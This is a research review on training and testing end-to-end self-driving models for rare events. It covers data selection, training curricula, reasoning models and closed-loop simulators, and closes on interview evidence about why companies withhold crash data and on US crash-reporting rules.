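The distance rule addresses the weakness of using uncertainty alone, because a clip has to be new and resemble a known failure. However, Lim and colleagues don't compare their selection with 1,400 random clips from the same pool, so we don't know how much the selection contributed to their result.

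Data selection can also limit what a car is able to do. Their model chooses from 8,192 fixed paths, made by grouping recorded ones. Each group had to contain at least five recorded paths, so a swerve that was recorded only once can't have a path of its own. The researchers added mirror images of turns and lane changes to offset the shortage of them, but acknowledge that rare situations still have fewer suitable paths nearby and that the car can't make a tight U-turn.

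Much less is known about selection at the largest scale. KE:SAI, whose open model did well on public data, describes the 80,000 hours behind NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 as curated, proprietary and likely selected from more than a million hours. If so, NVIDIA kept less than 8%. NVIDIA has released the model's weights and the code to run it, but not the 80,000 hours or the training recipe, so outsiders can't tell what share of the training went to rare events.

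### Whether the order matters

*Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental search for a good order of training scenes, instead of assuming that training should go from easy to hard. The researchers trained ten copies of a planner on ten different mixtures of scenes for 25,000 steps each, tested them, and kept the best. The next ten copies started with what the best had learned and trained on altered or combined versions of their mixtures. After 12 rounds and three million training steps, the researchers averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed schedule of six stages that takes 300,000 steps.

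The schedule starts with dense traffic in which cars follow one another, then moves to smooth driving with wide gaps and then to fast, crowded traffic. It then covers quiet roads with complicated edges, slow driving with large safety margins, and finally calm traffic, so it does not get steadily harder. The researchers compared it with three other methods that could use the same 400 recorded Waymo scenes and variations on them.

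| Training method | Overall score | Waymo scenes completed (%) | nuScenes scenes completed (%) | nuScenes collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes as they are | 78.6 | 79.6 | 65.5 | 22.2 |
| Easy to hard | 79.8 | 81.0 | 66.5 | 22.9 |
| Dangerous variations | 80.1 | 81.6 | 66.5 | 20.0 |
| Six-stage schedule | 82.7 | 85.4 | 69.2 | 21.9 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs on 100 Waymo scenes and 83 nuScenes scenes. The schedule's lead in overall score is larger than the variation between runs. However, the schedule had more collisions on nuScenes than the method that trains on dangerous variations. It also had an advantage over the others because the search had used feedback from 100 other scenes from the same two datasets.

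Ye and colleagues did not test their six mixtures in a different order or all mixed together, so the gain may come from the mixtures and not from their order. When they replaced the search with random mixtures, the score dropped to 71.8, below the score from ordinary training on recorded scenes, but they ran this test only once.

Another way to order training is to narrow the set of scenes partway through. Lim and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 2,202 simulated scenes, then continued with only the 894 in which the car sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The second stage leaves out scenes where the car always succeeds, but also those where it always fails, which might include the rarest.

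KE:SAI also controls the order in which the model receives its inputs, withholding the car's speed and route points until later stages of training. With the same amount of computation, adding the route points in the last stage worked better than providing them from the start. Even in that stage, each of the three points was hidden 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples had none. This method addresses a cause of poor driving that extra rare clips might not fix, since a model that has learned to rely on the car's speed may do so in rare clips too.

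### What rare clips added on Waymo's benchmark

Xu and colleagues built a simple driving model on Google's Gemini Flash and improved it in steps to check their Rater Feedback Score. One of those steps also directly tested the effect of training on rare clips. Further training on the WOD-E2E clips raised the model's score from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal set of similar rare events, and adding images from all the cameras then raised it to 7.30.

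The gain of 0.08 from rare clips is small but probably worth having. Raising one clip in 50 from the minimum score of 4 to an 8 would produce the same gain. It was about as large as the gain from the extra cameras and came from only 2,037 clips, or about 11 hours of driving. The researchers report single scores without the variation between training runs, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

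The public leaderboard allows a wider comparison. Two of the models below use diffusion, refining rough or random paths into a plan. The other three are language models that also take images and write out their reasoning before giving a path.

| Model | Type | Training data besides WOD-E2E | Reward in reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model | CoVLA | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |
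| UniPlan | Diffusion | nuPlan | | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Language model | None | None | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | CARLA, NAVSIM, Waymo perception data | | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | nuPlan, nuScenes | Displacement error | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that extra datasets clearly helped the language models but improved the diffusion models only slightly. They suggest that written reasoning lets a model use what it learns from recordings that look very different, while diffusion models depend more on visual detail.

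The scores are weak support for this. HMVLM trained only on WOD-E2E and beat AutoVLA, which trained on two more datasets. Poutine had both extra data and a reward that matched the score, and its researchers credit much of its gain from reinforcement learning to that reward. The models also differ in their prompts and reasoning style. Measuring what a dataset adds would require training the same model with and without it.

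### Whether general reasoning can replace rare examples

A driver who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows not to hit it. A model with enough general knowledge of the world might also handle rare events it hadn't trained on, and companies would then have less need to collect or share data on them. Developers hope that models which reason in words before acting will be able to do this.

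Wagner and colleagues tested the idea on the unusual scenes of KITScenes LongTail. They ran each model zero-shot, meaning without training on the dataset. They also removed the reasoning from four models, either by hiding it from the part that plans the path or by cutting it short. On their multi-maneuver score, a plan that matches none of the reference paths gets about 3.5 out of 10.

| Model | Kind | Score | Score without reasoning |
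|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning model for driving | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning model for driving | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Reasoning model for robots | 4.40 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General model | 4.18 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General model | 4.05 | |
| OneVL | Reasoning model for driving | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 3.57 | |
| DMAD | End-to-end model, no reasoning | 3.52 | |
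| UniAD | End-to-end model, no reasoning | 3.29 | |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning model for driving | 3.13 | 3.30 |

In favour of the idea, three general models with no special training for driving all beat UniAD and DMAD, which were built for the task. Stronger general models are now available and might do better.

But the best score was only 5.06, and Alpamayo 2's median was 3.5, the score of a plan that matches nothing. Most models averaged between 3 and 5. Wagner and colleagues note that a plan that is reasonable but ignores the instruction typically scores around 4.

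The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning made the best models better. Removing it changed the scores very little, and three of the four models improved slightly without it. Raising the randomness of Alpamayo's reasoning until the text became nonsense changed its paths only moderately. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning and still scored below UniAD. Alpamayo's lead may therefore come from its training data. The data for its first version included 80,000 curated hours, while UniAD learned from the few hours in nuScenes.

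Even so, models often fail to follow their written reasoning when it is better than their path. When the researchers used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the written actions into a path, scores rose for eight of the ten reasoning models they tested, by up to 1.34 points. Scores fell by almost 0.4 for both versions of Alpamayo, the two best planners, so their own paths were usually better than the ones made from their written actions.

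The highest score this method can reach is low, because short descriptions such as "brake" or "steer left" leave out much detail. The human drivers' own actions scored only 5.93 when reduced to the same descriptions. A model that reasoned perfectly would still need good control over the path, which it usually learns from driving data.

Written reasons may be more useful during training. Huang and colleagues, who built nuReasoning, trained driving models with and without the dataset's written explanations. The explanations improved planning even when the model wrote no reasoning while driving. This fits Wagner and colleagues' results, since a model can benefit from learning why a driver slowed down without having to write the reason each time. The explanations came with rare clips, so general reasoning and rare data are not simple alternatives.

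None of these results compares the two approaches directly. KITScenes has 500 training clips, but the zero-shot test didn't use them, so it can't show whether UniAD trained on rare clips would catch up with a general model trained on none. A better experiment would train copies of one strong reasoning model on increasing numbers of rare clips. If adding clips soon stopped improving the copies, their ability to handle rare events would come mostly from general knowledge.

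### Whether any benchmark publishes a curriculum

None of the main benchmarks for whole driving includes the kind of curriculum that Wayve seems to have asked for. WOD-E2E, KITScenes and nuReasoning supply training clips, but entrants decide what else to train on, how often to use each clip and in what order. Researchers could build a curriculum from nuReasoning's difficulty scores, although most of its clips have similar scores.

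Ye and colleagues have published their six mixtures, the selected scenes and the trained planners. This release provides a curriculum and a test of it, but it is based on 400 recorded scenes in a simple simulator. KE:SAI's release is closer to whole driving. It includes the data, the code, the three training stages and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, and one command tests the model on six benchmarks. Its curriculum mainly controls what information the model receives, and nothing in it is specific to rare events.

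Entrants to the WOD-E2E leaderboard don't train on a fixed mix of clips, so nobody can tell whether Poutine won because of its data, its reward or its design. A benchmark could solve this with two rankings. In one, every entrant would train on the same clips, weighted the same way, so that only the models differed. In the other, every entrant would train the same model but choose the clips to train it on. This second ranking would measure how much rare-event data helps.

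## Simulated rare events and tests in which traffic reacts

To rank training mixes, researchers need a test that shows which model drives better, and a recording of a rare event is not enough on its own. Suppose a sofa falls off a trailer and the recorded driver brakes, but the model under test steers left. The test then has to simulate the view from the left lane and how a driver approaching in that lane would react.

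### Events written by hand

CARLA works much like a driving game. Artists build the towns, and programmers script each event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars or an oncoming driver running a red light, to start when the test car reaches a certain point. The simulator draws new images from wherever the car goes, moves the traffic, and records collisions and broken rules. Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark on which Wagner and colleagues checked their score, has 44 types of scripted event (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Risk Semantic Distillaion from VLM*).

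Scripts make rare events easy to produce in simulation. Gorgülü and colleagues recorded their TaCarla dataset in the CARLA simulator, on routes with 36 types of event. It contains more than 2.85 million frames at ten per second, or about 79 hours. The car must make way for an emergency vehicle in 268 of its scenarios, compared with 19 in Bench2Drive's training data. The researchers also point out that an older CARLA dataset has only front-facing cameras and a lidar, so a model trained on it cannot detect an ambulance approaching from behind.

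In these datasets, a program does the driving that a model copies. Bench2Drive's program was trained with reinforcement learning and may weave from side to side. TaCarla's program follows rules, tends to keep to moderate speeds, and turns right more often than left because of how the routes are laid out. Both datasets still over-represent driving straight along the route.

A larger weakness is that the scripts contain only events that somebody thought of, like the class list of an object detector. CARLA's images also look different from real ones, so a model that handles a simulated ambulance may still miss a real one. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, has both real recordings and CARLA scenes, but only the CARLA scenes allow closed-loop tests. In those tests, two planners had almost the same driving score over 85 routes, 0.65 and 0.63, but one got further along its routes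 and the other broke fewer rules. The real recordings could not show this difference because the recorded driver had already determined how far the car went.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

A second approach starts with a real clip and turns it into a place that a simulated car can drive through. The usual method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. Moving vehicles get their own groups of blobs, which the simulator can shift around. To draw a new view, it follows a ray from each pixel into the scene and blends the blobs that the ray meets:

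$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$, counting from the nearest, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity, so a blob behind a solid car adds nothing to the picture.

HUGSIM, a simulator of this kind, scores a model by multiplying the share of the route it completes by its average score for safety and comfort along the way. NeuroNCAP uses a related method to stage dangerous situations in real scenes. NVIDIA's AlpaSim does the same for scenes from the company's own dataset.

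The blobs only have to look right from the recording car's path. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran UniAD's object detector on images rendered from that path and from 3 metres to one side. They also measured image realism with FID, which is lower when a set of images looks more like real ones.

| Images | Detection score on the path | Detection score 3 m away | FID on the path | FID 3 m away |
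|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | | | |
| NeuroNCAP | 0.125 | 0.104 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| HUGSIM | 0.241 | 0.197 | 37.4 | 60.7 |
| AETHER | 0.265 | 0.242 | 16.9 | 25.5 |

AETHER, the paper's own simulator, did best because it runs each image through a network that repairs blur and holes. Even so, the detector's score fell by about 30% while the car was still on the recorded path. A model that crashes in such a scene may have failed because of flaws in the simulated images.

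AETHER therefore marks a moment of a test as trustworthy only if the car is within a set distance of the recorded path (3 metres for UniAD, 2 for VAD) and points within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. 78% of moments were trustworthy, but only 64% of the collisions that the planners caused happened during those moments. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it can exclude a swerve around a fallen sofa, which can easily carry a car more than 3 metres sideways.

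The choice of scenes can also make a realistic simulator an easy test. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that HUGSIM's 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. A planner without cameras scored 32.2% on them, and one with cameras scored 36.4%.

### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

HUGSIM, NeuroNCAP and AlpaSim's public challenge mostly move other vehicles along recorded or scripted paths. To see how much this matters, AETHER ran four planners through the same 55 scenes twice, first with replayed traffic and then with traffic that reacts. A reacting vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a car-following rule.

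| Collisions in 656 paired runs | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the planner | 113 | 139 |
| Not caused by the planner | 195 | 9 |

With replayed traffic, almost all the collisions that the planner didn't cause were rear-end crashes, and only 6% of them followed hard braking. The planner had gone a little slower than the human driver in the recording, and the car behind drove into it. According to the paper's abstract, replay also hides collisions that planners cause, but the rise in these from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic is small enough to be chance. The four planners ranked the same with both kinds of traffic, so replay distorted the reasons for failure more than the ranking.

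Vehicles that only brake along a fixed path can't swerve, panic or misjudge a gap, as people do in emergencies. Some researchers therefore train simulated drivers on recordings. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) puts such drivers into 288 difficult NAVSIM scenes and compares the acceleration, relative speed and time to collision of 1,715 vehicles with the recorded values. This is a reasonable check on ordinary behaviour, but the recorded drivers were responding to a human driver, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated ones respond properly to a car that does something the human didn't.

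AETHER's model of pedestrians is limited by how little data there is on reactions. In the model, the chance that a pedestrian at the kerb steps out during a short time $\Delta t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$, where the rate $\lambda$ depends on the gap to the nearest threatening car, whether that car is giving way, the waiting time, the distance to the kerb, walking speed and whether there is a marked crossing. The researchers fitted these effects to pedestrians in nuScenes, except for the effect of a car giving way, which they set by assumption because they had too few examples of it.

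### The AlpaSim challenge and Odyssey

In 2026 NVIDIA held a public challenge in AlpaSim. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, whose entry came third, describe the scoring. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\,1\right)$$

where $p$ is the car's progress as a share of the recorded driver's. A car that waits behind an accident and covers only 40% of the recorded distance gets half marks, even if waiting was wise.

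The simulator's other vehicles replay their recorded movements, which limits what models can learn from training there. Gao and colleagues tried making their model stop exactly where and for as long as the human had. This didn't help, partly because if the model sets off slightly late, a replayed car runs into it. Their final method never teaches the car to slow down. Training in the simulator cut the number of scenes failed because of steering errors from 56 to 16 out of 433, but the number failed because of front collisions stayed at 15. The scoring doesn't check traffic lights either, and Lim and colleagues, who also entered, acknowledge that their planner can drive through a red light.

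Gao and colleagues then tested their model and six others on four benchmarks without further training. NAVSIM and Odyssey scores go up to 100, while the other two benchmarks use a scale from 0 to 1. Odyssey is a closed-loop benchmark from October 2026 with 100 long routes and explicit directions.

| Model | Trained in AlpaSim | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | Yes | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.5 |
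| py123d_garage | Yes | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot | No | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 82.0 |
| DrivoR | No | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | No | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 |
| UniAD | No | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but drives badly in all three closed-loop tests. Results also differ between the closed-loop tests. WA-JEPA is level with the best on HUGSIM but fails more than half of the AlpaSim scenes. Gao and colleagues suggest that AlpaSim partly measures how well a model handles AlpaSim's images, since the two models trained on them are far ahead.

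Errors can accumulate over Odyssey's long routes, and a model must follow directions as well as react to traffic. However, the traffic in its public ranking doesn't react, and long routes contain mostly ordinary driving. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because Lao Siji was trained on recordings that overlap with 68 of the 100 routes, and py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route.

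### Scoring a plan without driving it

Closed-loop simulation is slow because each image depends on what the car did before. NAVSIM avoids this by showing the model one recorded moment and having it plan four seconds of driving. A program then calculates what would happen if the car followed the plan. In the original version, the other vehicles move as they did in the recording.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version, which adds a test of recovery. Before any model takes the test, they use Gaussian splatting to draw the scene as it might look four seconds later from a grid of nearby positions, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human ended up. The model plans again from each of these positions. The ones closest to where its first plan ended count most:

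$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_2^{\,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the score of the first plan, $\hat{x}$ is where that plan ended, and $s_2^{\,i}$ is the score of the plan that starts from position $x_i$. Other vehicles brake according to the same kind of car-following rule as in AETHER, but pedestrians still replay their recorded movements.

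Cao and colleagues compared the result with nuPlan's closed-loop simulator for 83 planners. Their test accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test, and needed a sixth as much simulation as nuPlan's. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings instead of images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the drawn images are good enough. It also doesn't show how well the test predicts driving on real roads, because nuPlan's scores come from simulation too.

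Each plan's score has two parts. The first multiplies together marks for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, so a zero on any of these gives zero overall. The second is a weighted average:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | 5 |
| Time to collision | 5 |
| Lane keeping | 2 |
| Comfort, compared with recent motion | 2 |
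| Comfort, extended | 2 |

These terms can reward the wrong response to a rare event. Suppose the labelling software gave no box to a mattress in the lane, and the recorded driver saw it early and slowed gently. A model that detects the mattress late and brakes hard to a safe stop loses both comfort marks, which are worth 4 of the 16 points, and some credit for progress. A model that never detects it and drives smoothly over it loses nothing, because the program has no record of the mattress.

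Cao and colleagues added a rule that cancels a penalty only if the recorded human driver committed the same fault in the scene. This partly answers the complaint by Xu and colleagues about necessary departures from the road. But if the human driver braked and the model steers onto a safe verge instead, the model still scores zero.

Preparing the scenes also removes some unusual conditions. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water droplets or flare on the cameras, as well as reconstructed scenes with low visual quality. Tests that depend on convincing images will tend to leave out heavy rain and low sun.

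### Turning ordinary video into surround-camera clips

Simulators can also supply training data or make existing video more useful. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes software that generates the side and rear views missing from dashcam footage.

1. A program works out the camera's path from the video, in metres, and smooths out the jitter.
2. Another program estimates how far away everything in the front view is. It uses these distances to place front-camera pixels where the side cameras would see them. The rear cameras see places that the car has already passed, so their pixels come from earlier frames.
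3. A video-generating model fills in the rest. It draws five new views one after another, using the geometry of each camera and the views already drawn, so that a lorry at the edge of one picture continues in the next.

The researchers adapted the video model using about 200,000 short clips, most of them from NVIDIA's public dataset. On scenes not used in training, its pictures matched each other far better than those of four rival methods. They still differed greatly from the real views, as the reported image quality corresponds to a typical pixel error of 22% to 26% of the full brightness range. Much of each side view is therefore a plausible guess, and a cyclist who comes up from behind without appearing in the front camera will be missing.

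The researchers then trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on different sets of clips and tested it on rare events in AlpaSim. The model needs four views. The front view was real, the telephoto view was cropped from it, and the software generated the left and right views.

| Extra training | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare NVIDIA clips, real views | 0.764 | 0% |
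| Rare NVIDIA clips, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.534 to 0.748. Training on random clips alone reached 0.716, so most of the gain came from extra training of any kind. Beyond that, rare clips added 0.048 with real views and 0.032 with generated ones. If those differences are real, generated views kept about two thirds of the benefit of rare clips.

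The differences may be due to chance. The paper reports a test of 53 events with two runs of each, but the percentages for the retrained models fit only 18 scenes (eight complex junctions, six uncommon vehicles, two groups of cyclists and two sets of roadworks). Those for the model without extra training fit 17 scenes, with one fewer junction. If these counts are right, the rates of 11.1%, 5.6% and 0% represent two, one and zero collisions. Even zero collisions in 18 independent scenes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The experiment is good evidence that generated views don't ruin the training, but only weak evidence that rare clips are better than random ones.

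The Waymo clips helped the model with cyclists, roadworks and unusual vehicles, but its score at complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the NVIDIA clips include 62 cases of police officers or workers directing traffic, while the Waymo clips include none. The NVIDIA clips also include 671 examples of cones or closures overriding the usual lanes, compared with 52 in the Waymo clips. So a large collection of rare events can lack the kind a test requires.

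The software also produced surround views from ordinary dashcam videos that the company Nexar collected, but the researchers show only example pictures. Nobody has yet measured whether a model drives better after training on converted dashcam footage, the most plentiful source.

### Generated events and self-play

Mobileye goes further and generates whole events. Its search tool, Meteor, finds a kind of situation that the driving software handles badly, such as small, low obstacles that blend into the road. A second tool, Genario, then creates photorealistic scenes of that kind. Mobileye says it can vary the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the weather and the light.

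Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write the aim as a contest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a kind of event, $G(s)$ is a supply of its variations, and $\ell$ is the error of the model $f_\theta$ on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. Meteor searches for the kind of event with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. Averaging over many variations prevents one mislabelled clip from dominating. The variations come from real recordings first, then from the generator when the recordings run out.

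They illustrate how slowly adding data alone would reduce error. If error falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes $10^{40}$ times as much data. The method may well be a better use of effort, but Mobileye has published no measurements of how much Genario's scenes improve its software. The company also says the goal is to extend real-world data, not replace it.

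Self-play trains a planner without recordings. Many copies of the planner drive in the same simulated streets, each rewarded for reaching its destination without crashing, and they all improve together. In February 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, reported training a planner this way over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Although the planner had never seen human driving data, it did better than earlier planners in simulations built from recorded traffic. Dangerous encounters happen constantly during such training, especially early on, and the other cars always react.

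That planner received the positions of other road users rather than camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the idea to a model that takes simple drawn pictures as input, which must still be adapted to real images. Self-play probably works best for rare events that arise from traffic itself, such as a badly timed merge. A falling sofa or a police officer waving cars through a red light will not appear unless somebody adds it to the simulator.

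### Whether simulation replaces shared recordings

Together, these methods are a serious argument against asking companies for rare-event data. A script or generator can produce a thousand versions of a child running into the road, including ones that end in a crash, which no fleet can safely record. Simulated traffic, unlike recorded traffic, can also react to the car. If self-play also teaches planning without human examples, researchers might need recordings only to learn what the world looks like, and recordings of ordinary driving would be enough for that.

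Each of these methods still depends on real events. Rebuilding a scene requires a recorded clip, and OpenLongTail requires a front-camera video. Genario starts from failures that Meteor found in recordings from Mobileye's customers. Even the self-play planners had to be tested on recorded scenes. With simulation, researchers need fewer recordings of each kind of event, perhaps only a handful, but they still need some record of every kind that matters, including kinds nobody would have thought to script. A dataset can easily lack one of these kinds, as the Waymo clips lack police officers.

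Recordings are also the only way to check whether a simulator is accurate. Very few studies have compared simulators with the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end model, replayed the first two seconds of each, and then let the model drive for eight seconds in simulation. Measurements such as the distance from the lane's centre agreed closely with those from the real car. The method is meant to reduce the amount of road testing needed. If the correlation between real and simulated results is $\rho$, a large number of extra simulated runs can reduce the variance of a road estimate to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its original value. In a separate experiment on nuPlan's junction scenes, $\rho^2$ was 0.57, which would more than halve the number of tests needed. The events from the road tests were junctions, bends and stops, so the close agreement may not extend to emergencies.

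In November 2026, Huang, Wan and colleagues tested whether a planner's improvement in simulation carried over to a full-size electric van (*Keep or Roll Back?*). They compared two versions of the planner, one of which had a higher simulated score after reinforcement learning. In each of six pairs of runs, they drove the two versions in random order along a 144-metre route with a left-hand curve, and the safety driver didn't know which was which. The improved version got further in all six pairs. If the two were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 64. But neither version finished the curve, at a top speed of 14 kilometres per hour. The simulated scores ranked the two versions correctly but gave little indication that both were unfit for this road.

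They also found that some of their planners improved on recordings from the cities used for development but got worse on recordings from Boston, so gains could disappear between cities before any road test. Approving changes based on a perfectly accurate score on the original cities would still have let through 8 of 15 such changes.

A controlled comparison on real rare events is harder still. *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds real junctions in CARLA, explains that its researchers ran no controlled road tests because the same road users never appear twice and because staging the traffic could endanger other people. Once a recording of a real emergency has been released, a more practical check is to start a simulator from it and see whether the simulated drivers and pedestrians respond as the real ones did.

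## Why companies seldom share rare-event data, and proposals for sharing it

Driving companies hold most of the recordings of real emergencies made with a full set of sensors, and they have published only a small selection. The best evidence on why they share so little comes from interviews with people who handle the data.

### Twelve interviews

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations about crash and near-miss recordings. Six worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and six for organisations that specialise in self-driving. The paper calls the interviewees company employees, which is slightly loose because three had academic affiliations and one of those was a professor. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two of the researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped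 the labels into themes.

The interviewees worked mainly with their own companies' recordings. None reported using outside crash or near-miss data to design a vehicle, and most used public datasets only for side purposes such as comparing algorithms or getting their work noticed. Their companies remotely set cars to save some situations chosen in advance, such as a vehicle overtaking in a tunnel. They also investigate problems after they occur, such as a driver taking over or a test driver noting an "uncomfortable side swerve". They search stored recordings as well, and generate variations on the events they find.

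All the interviewees thought sharing would be useful. A research scientist at a carmaker called it "crazy" that so many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. The interviewees also thought companies could overcome the usual practical objections. Most companies already blur faces, and they have ways to reduce the data they store and move. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies mainly lack a reason to share, and they identify two barriers.

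The first reason is that the recordings reveal how a company works. A computer-vision engineer explained that a cyclist hit by a car usually ends up on the road, so his team uses a person on the ground as a sign of this kind of crash. A rival who received the team's clips might work out that rule. Recordings can also reveal the design of the company's sensors, including unannounced prototypes, and how it prepares training data.

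The most sensitive thing the clips can reveal is where the system fails. An engineering manager described looking through the images that a model had got wrong, working out why, adding similar images to the training data and testing again. A collection built this way is close to a list of the system's weaknesses. Sharing the clips also carries a legal risk, because many rare events involve drivers breaking the law, for instance by using a phone. Drivers might stop letting companies record them if such clips became public.

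Rare clips are also expensive to find and label. Raw recordings don't mark critical moments, so somebody has to define what counts as critical and build tools to search for it. The engineering manager said her company had moved labelling in-house, with a team of 600 to 700 people in the United States.

The second barrier is that companies treat knowledge about safety as a competitive asset. One research leader called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market. Interviewees thought their own companies had different strengths, such as collecting, filtering or labelling data. If they are right, the companies could gain from an exchange. But no company can judge a rival's data without seeing it, and many keep their own recordings partly because they have not yet worked out what the recordings are worth.

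Sandhaus and colleagues compare sharing rare-event data to Volvo letting other carmakers freely use its patent on the modern seat belt. Sharing the data is harder than this comparison suggests, because Volvo gave up an advantage from a finished design, while a company that publishes its crash recordings also shows the public, its rivals and opposing lawyers where its cars went wrong.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

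Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk. They acknowledge that the views are Western and that they did not watch anyone at work.

Two further limits of the interviews matter for the Wayve argument. The participants were mostly engineers and researchers, and none had a legal role. They may be right that blurring faces solves most of the privacy problem, but a company's lawyers could disagree and probably have more say over a release. The interviews also took place before Waymo, NVIDIA and Motional published their recent datasets, so at least some companies have since found reasons to share.

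### Proposals that grew out of the interviews

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies describe dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a bus, in a shared simulator without releasing the sensor data or the software that handled them. This protects most of a company's secrets but discards the images. Wayve's researchers objected in 2021 to reducing a scene to a list of objects, and the same objection applies here. Such descriptions would be useful for testing planners but much less useful for training end-to-end models.

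They also want companies to help build standard simulated tests. Developers of language models already keep their training data private while competing on public benchmarks, and driving companies would benefit from shaping the tests that regulators and investors will use to judge them. This also calls for caution, since a company would probably prefer a test that its own cars pass.

University researchers could act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for a specific safety purpose. Several interviewees said they would be more open to this because it would improve their companies' reputations and expose less to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues add that universities should refuse any agreement that doesn't let them publish an adequate dataset. Otherwise, the data may just move from one private store to another.

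One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, which trains a model on data at each company and shares only the improved parameters. The interviewee said the method had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40 percent. It could help companies that don't trust each other get a better model, but outside researchers would still have no rare clips to examine or use for testing.

The last proposal is for governments to pay part of the cost of preparing data and to distinguish the knowledge companies must share for safety from the designs they may keep private. Sandhaus and colleagues point to aviation, where airlines report incidents in standard formats under systems that avoid punishing those who report. Rules for self-driving cars work differently.

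### What companies must report

In the United States, the main duty to report crashes comes from an order that the road safety agency, NHTSA, first issued in 2021. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA seeks to extend the reporting for three years and explains that the duties depend on the type of system. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions, while a Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver.

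| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Less serious crash with property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |
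| Near miss | No report | No report |

The 2025 version is looser than the previous one, which gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report every crash involving an automated driving system. NHTSA estimates that companies' annual reporting work has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The agency explains the longer deadline by saying that it often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contact it directly about notable crashes.

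Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the change for driver-assistance systems. If a car using such a system hits a barrier and has to be towed, but nobody goes to hospital and no air bag opens, the manufacturer no longer has to report it. This removes crashes that could reveal a software weakness before it injures anyone.

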